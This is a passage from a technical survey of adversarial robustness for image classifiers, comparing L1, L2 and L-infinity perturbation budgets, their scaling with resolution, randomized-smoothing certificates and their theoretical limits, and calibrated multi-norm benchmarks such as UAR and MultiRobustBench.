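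Training with a smaller L1 budget would probably sacrifice less accuracy. By the same approximation as for CIFAR-10, the L1 attack is stronger than the L-infinity attack when the largest gradient entry exceeds 1/16,256 of the sum at an L1 budget of 255, or 1/2,550 at a budget of 40. Training at 255 therefore has to spread the gradient much more evenly before the L1 attack stops being the stronger one. In Jiang and Singh's CIFAR-10 runs, raising the L1 budget from 6 to 18 lowered E-AT's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its L-infinity accuracy by 3.3. Croce and Hein used only 255 on ImageNet, so their results don't show how much less accuracy would be lost at 40.

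The benefit of fine-tuning would also look different at an L1 budget of 40. The L1 ball of radius 40 lies inside the ball of radius 255, so the fine-tuned Engstrom model should keep at least 24.0% robust accuracy at the smaller budget. The original model keeps about 6.8%, so the gain is at least 17 points, apart from differences between the test images. For XCiT-S, by the same reasoning, the lower bound after fine-tuning is only 28.4%, while the Debenedetti model in the 2026 evaluation has 36.0% without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a transformer could therefore add little L1 robustness at a budget of 40, even though at 255 it raises robust accuracy from almost zero.

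### What happens when an image gets larger

Part of the disagreement over budgets comes from image size. Suppose a perturbation raises all three colour values of one pixel by 0.1. Its L-infinity norm is 0.1, its L2 norm is about 0.17 and its L1 norm is 0.3. If the image doubles in width and height, the same area covers four pixels, or twelve colour values. The L-infinity norm is still 0.1, but the L2 norm doubles to about 0.35 and the L1 norm quadruples to 1.2.

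The same factors apply to a classifier that first averages each block of four pixels and then proceeds as before. If it is linear, each old weight becomes four weights of a quarter the size. The L1 norm of the weights stays the same, their L2 norm halves and their L-infinity norm falls to a quarter. Since the distance to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights, that distance stays the same in L-infinity, doubles in L2 and quadruples in L1. Budgets that grow by these factors keep the test equally hard for such a classifier.

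ImageNet images are 224 pixels wide and high, 7 times the 32 pixels of CIFAR-10 images, so L2 budgets should grow by a factor of 7 and L1 budgets by a factor of 49. The L-infinity budget for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR-10, so the table also shows the scaled budgets halved.

| Budgets | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 standard, 32 by 32 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Enlarged to 224 by 224 | 8/255 | 3.5 | 588 |
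| Enlarged and halved | 4/255 | 1.75 | 294 |
| Croce and Hein | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |
| Singh and colleagues | 4/255 | 2 | 75 |
| Scionis and colleagues | 4/255 | 3 | 40 |

Croce and Hein's budgets are close to the halved ones, although they derived them differently. This is partly because enlarging an image multiplies the geometric mean of the L1 and L-infinity budgets by 7, the same factor as the L2 budget, so the hull rule gives equivalent answers at every resolution. The 2026 L2 budget of 3 is 1.7 times the halved L2 budget, but the L1 budget of 40 is only about a seventh of the halved L1 budget. Scaled back to CIFAR-10 size, an L1 budget of 40 becomes 0.82, which is too small to move one colour value across its full range, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget can move twelve.

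A budget of 40 can still be reasonable, because the conversion assumes that an attacker changes a given share of the picture. If the attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, the L1 budget shouldn't grow with resolution, and 40 allows a larger perturbation than 12.

### Experiments that vary the resolution

A larger image also gives an attacker options that enlarging a small perturbation doesn't capture, such as patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. The L-infinity attack at a fixed budget therefore gets stronger as resolution rises. But the network sees more detail too, and Singh and colleagues tested which effect is larger. They took a ConvNeXt-B trained only on images of 224 by 224 pixels and tested it at other sizes. Accuracy is in percent:

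| L-infinity budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At small budgets, the benefit of the extra detail outweighs the effect of the stronger attack, but at 8/255 the reverse is true from 288 pixels upward. For L2, the reported gains are only marginal when the budget grows in proportion to the image width. A fixed L2 budget would make the test relatively easier as images get larger, so some of the apparent robustness would come from the choice of budget.

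*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found a similar pattern with ImageNet images resized to 56, 112 and 224 pixels. Networks protected by JPEG compression or a smoothing filter were more robust on larger images at small budgets, but their accuracy on larger images fell faster as the budget grew. Without a defense, accuracy under attack was at most 3.1% at every size, too low to show a trend.

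*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) instead found that vulnerability rises with resolution. It used photographs of dogs and churches at several sizes and estimated that the number of dimensions along which the images vary stayed almost constant. A classifier that averaged the extra pixels would not become more vulnerable at a fixed budget in any of the three norms. The rise suggests that real networks respond to fine detail that an attacker can exploit, so the factors of 7 and 49 are only a rough guide to how hard a test is.

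*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) kept the image size fixed and restricted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 to k of the input coordinates. Success depended on roughly ε∞ × k in L-infinity and ε2 × √k in L2, as the dual norms predict if the gradient entries are of similar size. These powers of k can't be used directly to rescale budgets for larger images, because enlarging an image divides each coordinate's influence among more pixels, whereas in this experiment each coordinate keeps its influence as k grows.

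*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the L2 norm by √d to compare ImageNet defenses with different input sizes. Its budget of √0.001 corresponds to a typical change of eight grey levels per colour value. At 224 by 224 pixels, this equals an ordinary L2 budget of 12.3, about four to six times the budgets of 2 and 3 used in the other evaluations.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares attacks at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels using the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 norm divided by d. On one of its three datasets, the most robust model was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and a CLIP-based classifier with JPEG compression at 400. The ranking of defenses can therefore depend on image size even when the measure adjusts for resolution.

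## Turning an L2 certificate into an L-infinity certificate

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size, unlike the verification methods behind MMR-Universal. It certifies an L2 radius, which researchers have converted to an L-infinity radius with the containment rule from the first section.

### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier built from it labels an image in three steps:

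1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the class that comes up most often.

A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. To find how far the image can move before the majority changes, suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and the base classifier labels a noisy copy A with probability p. An attacker then perturbs the image. The certificate must hold for every base classifier with this p, including the one most vulnerable to the perturbation.

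Cohen and colleagues show that the worst base classifier is linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. Along that direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the noisy copies to fall on the A side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. The majority changes when the image reaches the boundary, so

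certified L2 radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where pA and pB are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier gives the right answer on 99% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit by sampling, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also caps the radius. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) used 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 samples get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ.

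On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. The last two radii are the ImageNet L2 budgets from the previous section. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) raised the share certified at a radius of 2 to 28% by training the base classifier on perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier.

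### Dividing by √d

The containment rule implies that an L2 certificate of radius r covers every L-infinity perturbation of size up to r/√d. In the table, the third column is the L2 radius needed to cover the usual L-infinity budget, and the last column is the L-infinity radius that a certificate at the usual L2 budget covers.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | L2 radius needed | Usual L2 budget | L-infinity radius it certifies |
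|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | 2 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2 | 1.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3 | 2.0/255 |

The L2 radius needed for an L-infinity certificate is two to four times the usual L2 budget. On ImageNet, the largest noise level Salman and colleagues used was σ = 1. At that level, 100,000 samples can certify an L2 radius of at most 3.8, even if every sample gets the same label, so these networks can't certify an L-infinity radius of 4/255 for any image.

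The conversion to L1 doesn't depend on the dimension, because the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius. An L2 certificate of 0.5 therefore covers an L1 budget of 0.5, which is far below the usual 12. Since no colour value can change by more than 1, an L2 radius of √12, or 3.46, would cover an L1 budget of 12. A CIFAR-10 certificate of that size would cover all three standard budgets. Salman and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results only up to a radius of 2.25, where they certify 16% to 17% of images.

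### Smoothing against direct certification

Salman and colleagues converted L2 certificates to L-infinity to compare smoothing with methods that certify L-infinity directly. They chose an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which requires an L2 radius of only 0.435.

| Method | Certified at 2/255 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, converted from L2 | 68.2 | 86.2 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 63.8 | 80.7 |
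| Wong and Kolter, ensemble | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Wong and Kolter, single network | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0 | 70.2 |

In 2019, an L2 method therefore held the record for L-infinity certificates. Part of its lead probably came from extra training data, since the 68.2% is the best result across all the paper's networks, some of which were trained on additional images. Interpolating between the paper's L2 results gives about 62% at an L2 radius of 0.435 without extra data and 68% with it. The lower figure is still well above the results for the two single networks with direct certificates, and about level with the ensemble's. On ImageNet, the reported lead was 8.2 points at 1/255.

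The choice of 2/255 favoured smoothing, which is ahead of direct methods at that budget but behind them at 8/255. At the larger budget, the same conversion needs an L2 radius of 1.74, and Salman and colleagues certify 24% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, or 25% with extra data. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) tested SABR, a direct method, on 1,000 images and certified 60.3% at 2/255 and 36.3% at 8/255. The comparison is inexact because the networks and training data differ.

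*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses both budgets on CIFAR-10. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, as the unquestioned state of the art at 8/255. SABR is not one of these methods, so the best current figure at 8/255 should be higher than SABR's 36.3%.

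### What the conversion loses

For many classifiers, dividing by √d greatly understates the L-infinity radius. If a linear classifier uses k coordinates with equal weights, its L-infinity distance to the boundary is its L2 distance divided by √k. With k = 383 on CIFAR-10, the true L-infinity radius is 2.8 times the converted one. If the classifier uses a single coordinate, the true radius is 55 times the converted one.

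Smoothing uses only the class probabilities under noise, not information about which coordinates matter. Cohen and colleagues prove that the perturbations guaranteed to be safe given these probabilities alone form exactly an L2 ball. For any perturbation outside the ball, there is a base classifier with the same probabilities for which the perturbation changes the smoothed prediction. If the perturbation is a corner of an L-infinity ball, that base classifier is linear, with weights of equal size on all coordinates. So for Gaussian noise, r/√d is the largest L-infinity radius that can be certified from the class probabilities.

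The remaining option is to change the noise distribution. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distributions might give similarly natural guarantees for other norms, and three papers tested this in 2020.

### Noise of other shapes

Yang, Duan and colleagues found that the best shape of noise for each norm is usually not the norm's own ball. The best noise is uniform over a cube for L1 perturbations and spherical for L2 perturbations. For L-infinity perturbations, the ideal shape is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from, but in high dimensions it is close to a sphere, though not to a cube.

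If the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the noisy copies of an image fill a cube. Changing one colour value by 0.1 shifts the cube along one axis, and the two cubes still share 90% of their volume. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level (1/255) leaves an overlap of (254/255)^3,072, or about six millionths. With so little overlap, a base classifier could label the noisy copies of the two images completely differently. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that in d dimensions this noise can never certify an L-infinity radius larger than 1/d, which is worse than the 1/√d scaling of Gaussian noise.

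With cube-shaped noise, Yang, Duan and colleagues certified 18% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 3% for the best earlier method. With better training and extra data, they reached 33%. On ImageNet, they certified up to 39% at the same radius. These were large improvements, but a radius of 4 is well below the usual L1 budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and at least 40 on ImageNet.

### Why L-infinity is harder in high dimensions

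Kumar and colleagues give the simplest argument that no noise distribution will do much better than Gaussian noise in L-infinity, assuming that the noise is independent, symmetric and identically distributed across coordinates. Their argument uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent terms partly cancel. An attacker who raises every coordinate by ε shifts the sum by εd, with no cancellation. A shift comparable to the noise is enough to change the majority vote, so ε only has to be about σ/√d.

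Their full bound for L-infinity is

certified radius ≤ σ/(2√2 × √d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

If pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, this upper bound is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d. Other independent noise can improve on Gaussian noise by at most a factor of about three at this confidence. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the upper bound is 2.3/255, which is below 4/255.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, so the noise around an image and the noise around a perturbed copy must be hard to tell apart. This requires the noise in the direction of the perturbation to be roughly as large as the perturbation. An L-infinity ball extends to ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras'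 theorem the total variance must be of order ε²d², or ε²d per coordinate. For L1 and L2, a constant amount of noise per coordinate is enough. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is "almost an optimal" approach for L-infinity.

"Almost" refers to how the noise grows with d. The constants still allow a large gap between the noise Gaussian smoothing needs and the lower bounds. For an ImageNet budget of 4/255 and class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, Gaussian smoothing needs σ = 9.0. The bound of Kumar and colleagues requires at least 4.3 for any independent noise, and the explicit bound of Blum and colleagues requires only 0.30 on average.

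Yang, Duan and colleagues have the most general result, which even allows the noise to depend on the image. They ask for two properties:

- Robustness: if a class has a clear majority at one image, it keeps its majority at every image within ε.
- Accuracy: for any two images at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier can still tell their noisy copies apart.

In L-infinity, ε can provably be at most of order 1/√d. Each image corresponds to a distribution of noisy copies, and the two properties require distances between distributions to roughly follow distances between images. If d changes of size 1, each to a different coordinate, are added together with random signs, the total still has an L-infinity norm of 1. But d steps of equal size between probability distributions typically add up to at least order √d times one step, so the two kinds of distance can't match without a distortion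 of that order. L1 and L2 have no such mismatch, and the limit on ε doesn't shrink with d.

### How far the limits apply to images

The accuracy condition that Yang, Duan and colleagues call very mild is quite demanding in L-infinity. Two photographs that differ in one colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at an L-infinity distance of 1, so the condition requires their noisy copies to remain distinguishable. An image classifier doesn't need to distinguish them, because noise can hide any single colour value and still leave a large object visible.

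Cohen and colleagues point out that images can also tolerate more noise at higher resolution. If an image doubles in width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves independent noise, so σ can double with no loss of the original content. The certified L2 radius then doubles, but so does √d, and the converted L-infinity radius stays the same. Blum and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the required noise will eventually drown out the useful information. That follows if the image's information doesn't grow with d, but enlarging a photograph adds just enough redundancy to offset the noise.

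The limit is still severe at commonly used resolutions. With noise of 4.3 per coordinate, averaging each colour over blocks of 50 by 50 pixels reduces the noise to 0.09, but it leaves a 224-pixel image only about four blocks wide.

These theorems limit what someone can prove from class probabilities under noise, not how robust a network can be in L-infinity. Direct methods examine the network's weights, which is how SABR can certify more than converted smoothing at 8/255. Yang, Duan and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier, and they cite an algorithm that does so but runs 100 times slower. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also looks for a way around these limits by analysing the certification process.

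### Certified training for several norms

Jiang and colleagues train networks for direct certificates in both L2 and L-infinity. Their method, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which passes a box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, the network classifies every input in the box correctly. Large boxes give very loose bounds, so for both norms CURE follows SABR, which first finds a harmful perturbation and then propagates only a small box around it.

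Three versions of CURE, "Joint", "Max" and "Random", combine L2 and L-infinity much as "avg", "max" and SAT do in adversarial training. "Scratch" extends "Max" with a term that pulls the bounds for the two norms toward each other, and it also mixes in weight updates from ordinary training. Both additions are similar to those in RAMP. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they raise the certified union accuracy from 16.8% to 26.3%. "Finetune" starts from an L-infinity-trained network. No version trains on L1, but a verification program checks all three norms afterwards.

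The table compares the certified union accuracy, in percent, of training on one norm with that of the best version of CURE. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budgets (L-infinity, L2, L1) | L-infinity only | L2 only | Best CURE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 94.9 | 2.6 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | 0.3, 1, 2 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 70.5 |
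| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 60.3 | 5.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, 0.14, 0.28 | 12.9 | 2.9 | 23.5 |

(The abstract's figures of 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% are gains over L-infinity training in percentage points, not levels of union accuracy.)

On CIFAR-10, multi-norm training gains 25.8 points at the larger budgets but only 0.9 at the smaller ones, or nine images out of 1,000. On MNIST, the gain falls from 32.0 to 2.6 points. But small budgets don't always remove the tradeoff. On CIFAR-100, multi-norm training still gains 15.6 points at the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets.

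Part of the apparent tradeoff may come from the verification. At the larger CIFAR-10 budgets, the L-infinity-trained network has a certified accuracy of 36.3% in L-infinity, 6.0% in L2 and 3.8% in L1. Yet the L-infinity-trained network of Croce and Hein withstood L2 attacks of the same size on 59.7% of images. The two networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that many images without a certificate are safe or nearly so. The L1 figure is also suspicious because it is lower than the L2 figure. For a linear classifier with k equal weights, an L1 attack of size 1 is stronger than an L2 attack of size 0.5 only if k is below 4. Jiang and colleagues say that L1 verification gives looser bounds.

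Smoothing provides a useful comparison, because one L2 certificate can cover all three balls. At the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets, an L2 radius of 0.5 is enough, since it contains the L1 ball of radius 0.5 and the L-infinity ball of radius 2/255. At the larger budgets, the L-infinity ball requires 1.74, which also covers the other two. In percent, the certified union accuracies are:

| CIFAR-10 budgets | L2 radius needed | Smoothing, Salman and colleagues | Smoothing with extra data | Best CURE version |
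|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 58 | 63 | 61.2 |
| 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 1.74 | 24 | 25 | 29.3 |

A 2019 method designed only for L2 is therefore close to the best multi-norm training at the smaller budgets and about five points behind at the larger ones. It uses a much deeper network, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

The same containment applies to Jiang and colleagues' L2-trained networks. The one trained at a radius of 0.25 has a certified union accuracy of 5.8% at the smaller budgets. The one trained at 0.5 is certified at that L2 radius on 56.5% of images, so its union accuracy at the smaller budgets must be at least 56.5%. Doubling the L2 training radius therefore improves union accuracy at these budgets nearly as much as training on both norms does.

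## Matching budgets by how hard they are to defend against

Another way to set budgets is to train networks against each attack and choose budgets that leave them with similar accuracy. Unlike containment, volume and the hull rule, this method depends on how networks behave. It gives every network the same budgets, whereas Duhme and colleagues fit the budget to each network under test.

### How a narrow range of budgets misleads

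Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes (every tenth one) at 224 by 224 pixels. They used five types of attack: L-infinity, L2, L1, a JPEG attack that changes the frequency coefficients of the compressed image, and an elastic attack that moves pixels instead of recolouring them.

Within each type, the budget doubled from one attack to the next, from 1/255 to 32/255 in L-infinity, from 0.59 to 18.8 in L2 and from 37.5 to 2,400 in L1. Kang and colleagues trained networks at each budget and tested them against all 32 attacks, including those of the other two types. Every attack was targeted, meaning that it had to produce a specific wrong answer chosen at random.

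To show how much the range of budgets matters, they deliberately left out the small budgets for L1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large ones for L-infinity and L2. Without them, L1 looked like a stronger attack than L-infinity, L2 or JPEG, and training on the other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic ones. Both impressions disappeared when the same networks were compared over the full range. Most of the multi-norm comparisons in earlier sections use a single budget per norm, which is the narrowest range possible.

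Even across a wide range of budgets, doubling the budget may not strengthen every attack equally. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that don't depend on how an attack's strength grows with its budget. For instance, they compared L2 training at budgets from 1.18 to 18.8 with L-infinity training at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The L2-trained networks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks and better against all the others. This held at every budget where L-infinity training was useful, so the result doesn't depend on how L2 budgets are matched to L-infinity budgets.

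### Calibrating to trained accuracy

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues turned the choice of range into a procedure:

1. Train networks against an attack at a series of budgets, each double the last.
2. For each test budget, record the best accuracy under attack that any of these networks reaches. The best network may have trained at a different budget.
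3. Set the ends of the range. The smallest budget is the largest one at which this trained accuracy stays within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on clean images. The largest budget is the first one that pushes trained accuracy below 25% or makes the images confusing to people.
4. From the budgets in this range, choose the six whose trained accuracies are closest to those for L-infinity at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. Closeness is the sum of the six absolute differences.

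The table gives the result for the 100 ImageNet classes, with trained accuracy in percent.

| L-infinity budget | Trained accuracy | L2 budget | Trained accuracy | L1 budget | Trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.6 | 0.59 | 85.0 | 37.5 | 84.4 |
| 2/255 | 82.1 | 1.18 | 83.5 | 75 | 82.7 |
| 4/255 | 76.2 | 2.35 | 79.6 | 300 | 76.3 |
| 8/255 | 66.9 | 4.71 | 72.6 | 600 | 68.9 |
| 16/255 | 40.1 | 9.41 | 59.1 | 1,200 | 56.4 |
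| 32/255 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 2,400 | 36.1 |

In the third row, a network trained on L-infinity attacks keeps 76.2% accuracy at 4/255, and one trained on L1 attacks keeps 76.3% at 300. The procedure therefore treats the two budgets as comparable, although the radii differ by a factor of 19,125. The L-infinity attacker can shift every colour value by four grey levels, while the L1 attacker can turn 100 pixels from black to white.

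The match is close at small budgets but poor at large ones. In the fifth row, the L2 and L1 attacks are 16 to 19 points easier to withstand than the L-infinity attack. There were few budgets to choose from, because doubling gives only seven L1 budgets between the two ends of the range and exactly six L2 budgets. A finer series of budgets would allow a closer match.

Kang and colleagues then define a score for a network against one type of attack, called UAR:

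UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets) / (sum of the six trained accuracies)

For L1, the trained accuracies add up to 404.8. If a network keeps 80%, 75%, 55%, 30%, 10% and 2% at the six L1 budgets, its accuracies add up to 252, which is 62% of 404.8, so its score is 62. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one trained on that attack. The code library *advex-uar*, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, includes the budgets and the trained accuracies, so scoring a new network takes six attack runs per attack type and no extra training.

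### Transfer between norms in calibrated scores

The scores below show how robustness in L-infinity and L2 changes with the training budget.

| Training | L-infinity score | L2 score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 17.2 | 86.7 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 83.9 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 79.8 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 74.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 70.8 |
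| L2, 2.35 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 84.7 |
| L2, 4.71 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| L2, 9.41 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 76.8 |
| L2, 18.8 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 68.3 |

L-infinity training at 4/255 gives slightly more L2 robustness than L2 training at the matching budget of 2.35, but at 16/255 it gives far less than L2 training at 9.41. L-infinity robustness therefore appears to transfer well to L2 in an experiment that trains only at 4/255, but badly in one that trains only at 32/255. Increasing the L2 training budget improves the L-infinity score over the whole range.

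OpenAI's summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), gives a similar example for L-infinity and L1. Stronger L-infinity training first raises a network's accuracy against an L1 attack and then lowers it, while its accuracy against an L-infinity attack stays about the same.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks on L-infinity and L1 attacks together, using the "max" strategy. With budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 1,200 for L1, the joint network scored 44 in L-infinity and 62 in L1. A network trained only on L1 attacks at 1,200 scored 59 in L-infinity and 87 in L1. The joint network was worse even in L-infinity, which the L1 network had never trained on. A real conflict between the two norms should not produce this result, so the joint training probably went wrong. Failed training can look like a tradeoff between norms even when the budgets are matched.

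### The usual ImageNet budgets on this scale

The calibration also gives a rough check on the three sets of ImageNet budgets from the section on L1 budgets of 255 and 40. The table lists the accuracy a specialised network would keep at each budget, estimated by interpolating between the trained accuracies above on a logarithmic scale.

| Budgets (L-infinity, L2, L1) | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
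| 4/255, 2, 255 | 76 | 81 | 77 |
| 4/255, 2, 75 | 76 | 81 | 83 |
| 4/255, 3, 40 | 76 | 77 | 84 |

By this measure, Croce and Hein's budgets are the best balanced of the three sets, with accuracies at most five points apart across the norms. An L1 budget of 40 is about as easy to defend against as an L-infinity budget of one grey level. Raising the L2 budget from 2 to 3 brings its difficulty closer to that of the L-infinity budget of 4/255, while lowering the L1 budget from 255 to 40 moves it further away. These estimates come from a 100-class task with targeted attacks, so accuracies would be lower on the full dataset and the balance might differ.

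### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 existing CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three are L-infinity attacks up to 0.1, L2 attacks up to 2.5 and L1 attacks up to 30, all in equal steps. Of the other six, two move pixels, one shifts colours, two change JPEG coefficients, and one limits the change in LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. The largest L-infinity budget is about 25/255, which can be enough to mislead people.

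Dai and colleagues don't match the budgets in advance. Instead, they correct for difficulty afterwards by dividing each accuracy by that of a reference network:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (network's accuracy under the attack) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack)

The reference accuracy is an average over three training runs at the same strength. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average ratio over the 180 attacks and clean images, and another by their lowest ratio.

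The average ratio divides at each strength and then averages the results, whereas UAR divides one sum by another. Suppose the reference accuracies at two strengths are 80% and 20%, and a network reaches 80% and 5%. UAR is then 100 × 85/100, or 85. The ratios at the two strengths, on the same scale, are 100 and 25, which average 62.5. UAR thus gives more weight to weak attacks, where accuracies are high, while the average ratio weights every strength equally.

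Dai and colleagues object to union accuracy because the hardest attack can determine it, as the L-infinity attack largely does at the standard CIFAR-10 budgets. Dividing a network's accuracy in each norm by that of the specialist in that norm changes the comparison considerably. The table shows these ratios for the ResNet-18 networks that Croce and Hein trained at those budgets.

| Training | L-infinity ratio | L2 ratio | L1 ratio | Union accuracy |
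|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Max" | 95 | 96 | 82 | 44.0 |
| Multi steepest descent | 93 | 96 | 83 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 89 | 97 | 89 | 42.4 |
| SAT | 85 | 99 | 91 | 40.4 |
| "Avg" | 85 | 100 | 88 | 40.1 |

"Max" has the highest union accuracy of the five methods, but its lowest ratio, 82% of the achievable accuracy in L1, is the worst. E-AT has the best lowest ratio, at 89%. Both rankings use the same budgets, networks and attacks.

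On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 from Madaan and colleagues, trained on all three norms and on extra images, has the highest average ratio, 67.8. The same architecture trained only on L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, comes second at 65.4. The same recipe with L-infinity attacks comes seventh, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that L2 training transfers better. The networks trained with "max", "avg" and multi steepest descent all rank below seventh, but they had no extra images. Extra images alone raise the leading network's average ratio by about four points, more than its 2.4-point lead over the L2-trained network.

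These rankings only partly concern the Lp norms, since two thirds of the attacks are of other types. The two attacks that move pixels are the hardest for the 16 networks, and no network averages more than 38.5 against the elastic attack. No network's lowest ratio exceeds 3.3, so every network does worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks. In those trained on LPIPS attacks, adding a million synthetic images raised the lowest ratio in each of the three Lp norms but lowered it for colour shifts and one of the pixel-moving attacks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, even when training used only L-infinity or L2 attacks. A larger network can therefore improve robustness in the norm it is trained on without improving it across attacks.

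They also use the reference networks to compute a stability constant. They take pairs of attacks whose reference accuracies differ by at most 3 points, where at least one attack comes from the tested network's own training. For each pair, they divide the difference in the tested network's accuracy by the difference in reference accuracy. The constant is the largest of these ratios. It ranges from 1,801 to 2,310 for L-infinity-trained networks. Since accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, the reference accuracies in the pairs that produce these constants must differ by less than 0.06 points. The constant therefore depends heavily on near-ties in reference accuracy, which could easily change with another training run.

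### When the reference networks change

A budget's difficulty depends on who trains the reference networks and how. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues calibrated budgets with a ResNet-56 and targeted attacks. The table compares the accuracies of their trained networks with those of two sets of specialists evaluated by Croce and Hein. Croce and Hein count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. The L2 and L1 values in the first row are interpolated.

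| Reference networks | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, targeted attacks | 71 | 82 | 61 |
| ResNet-18, any wrong answer | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16, any wrong answer | 65.6 | 81.7 | 70.2 |

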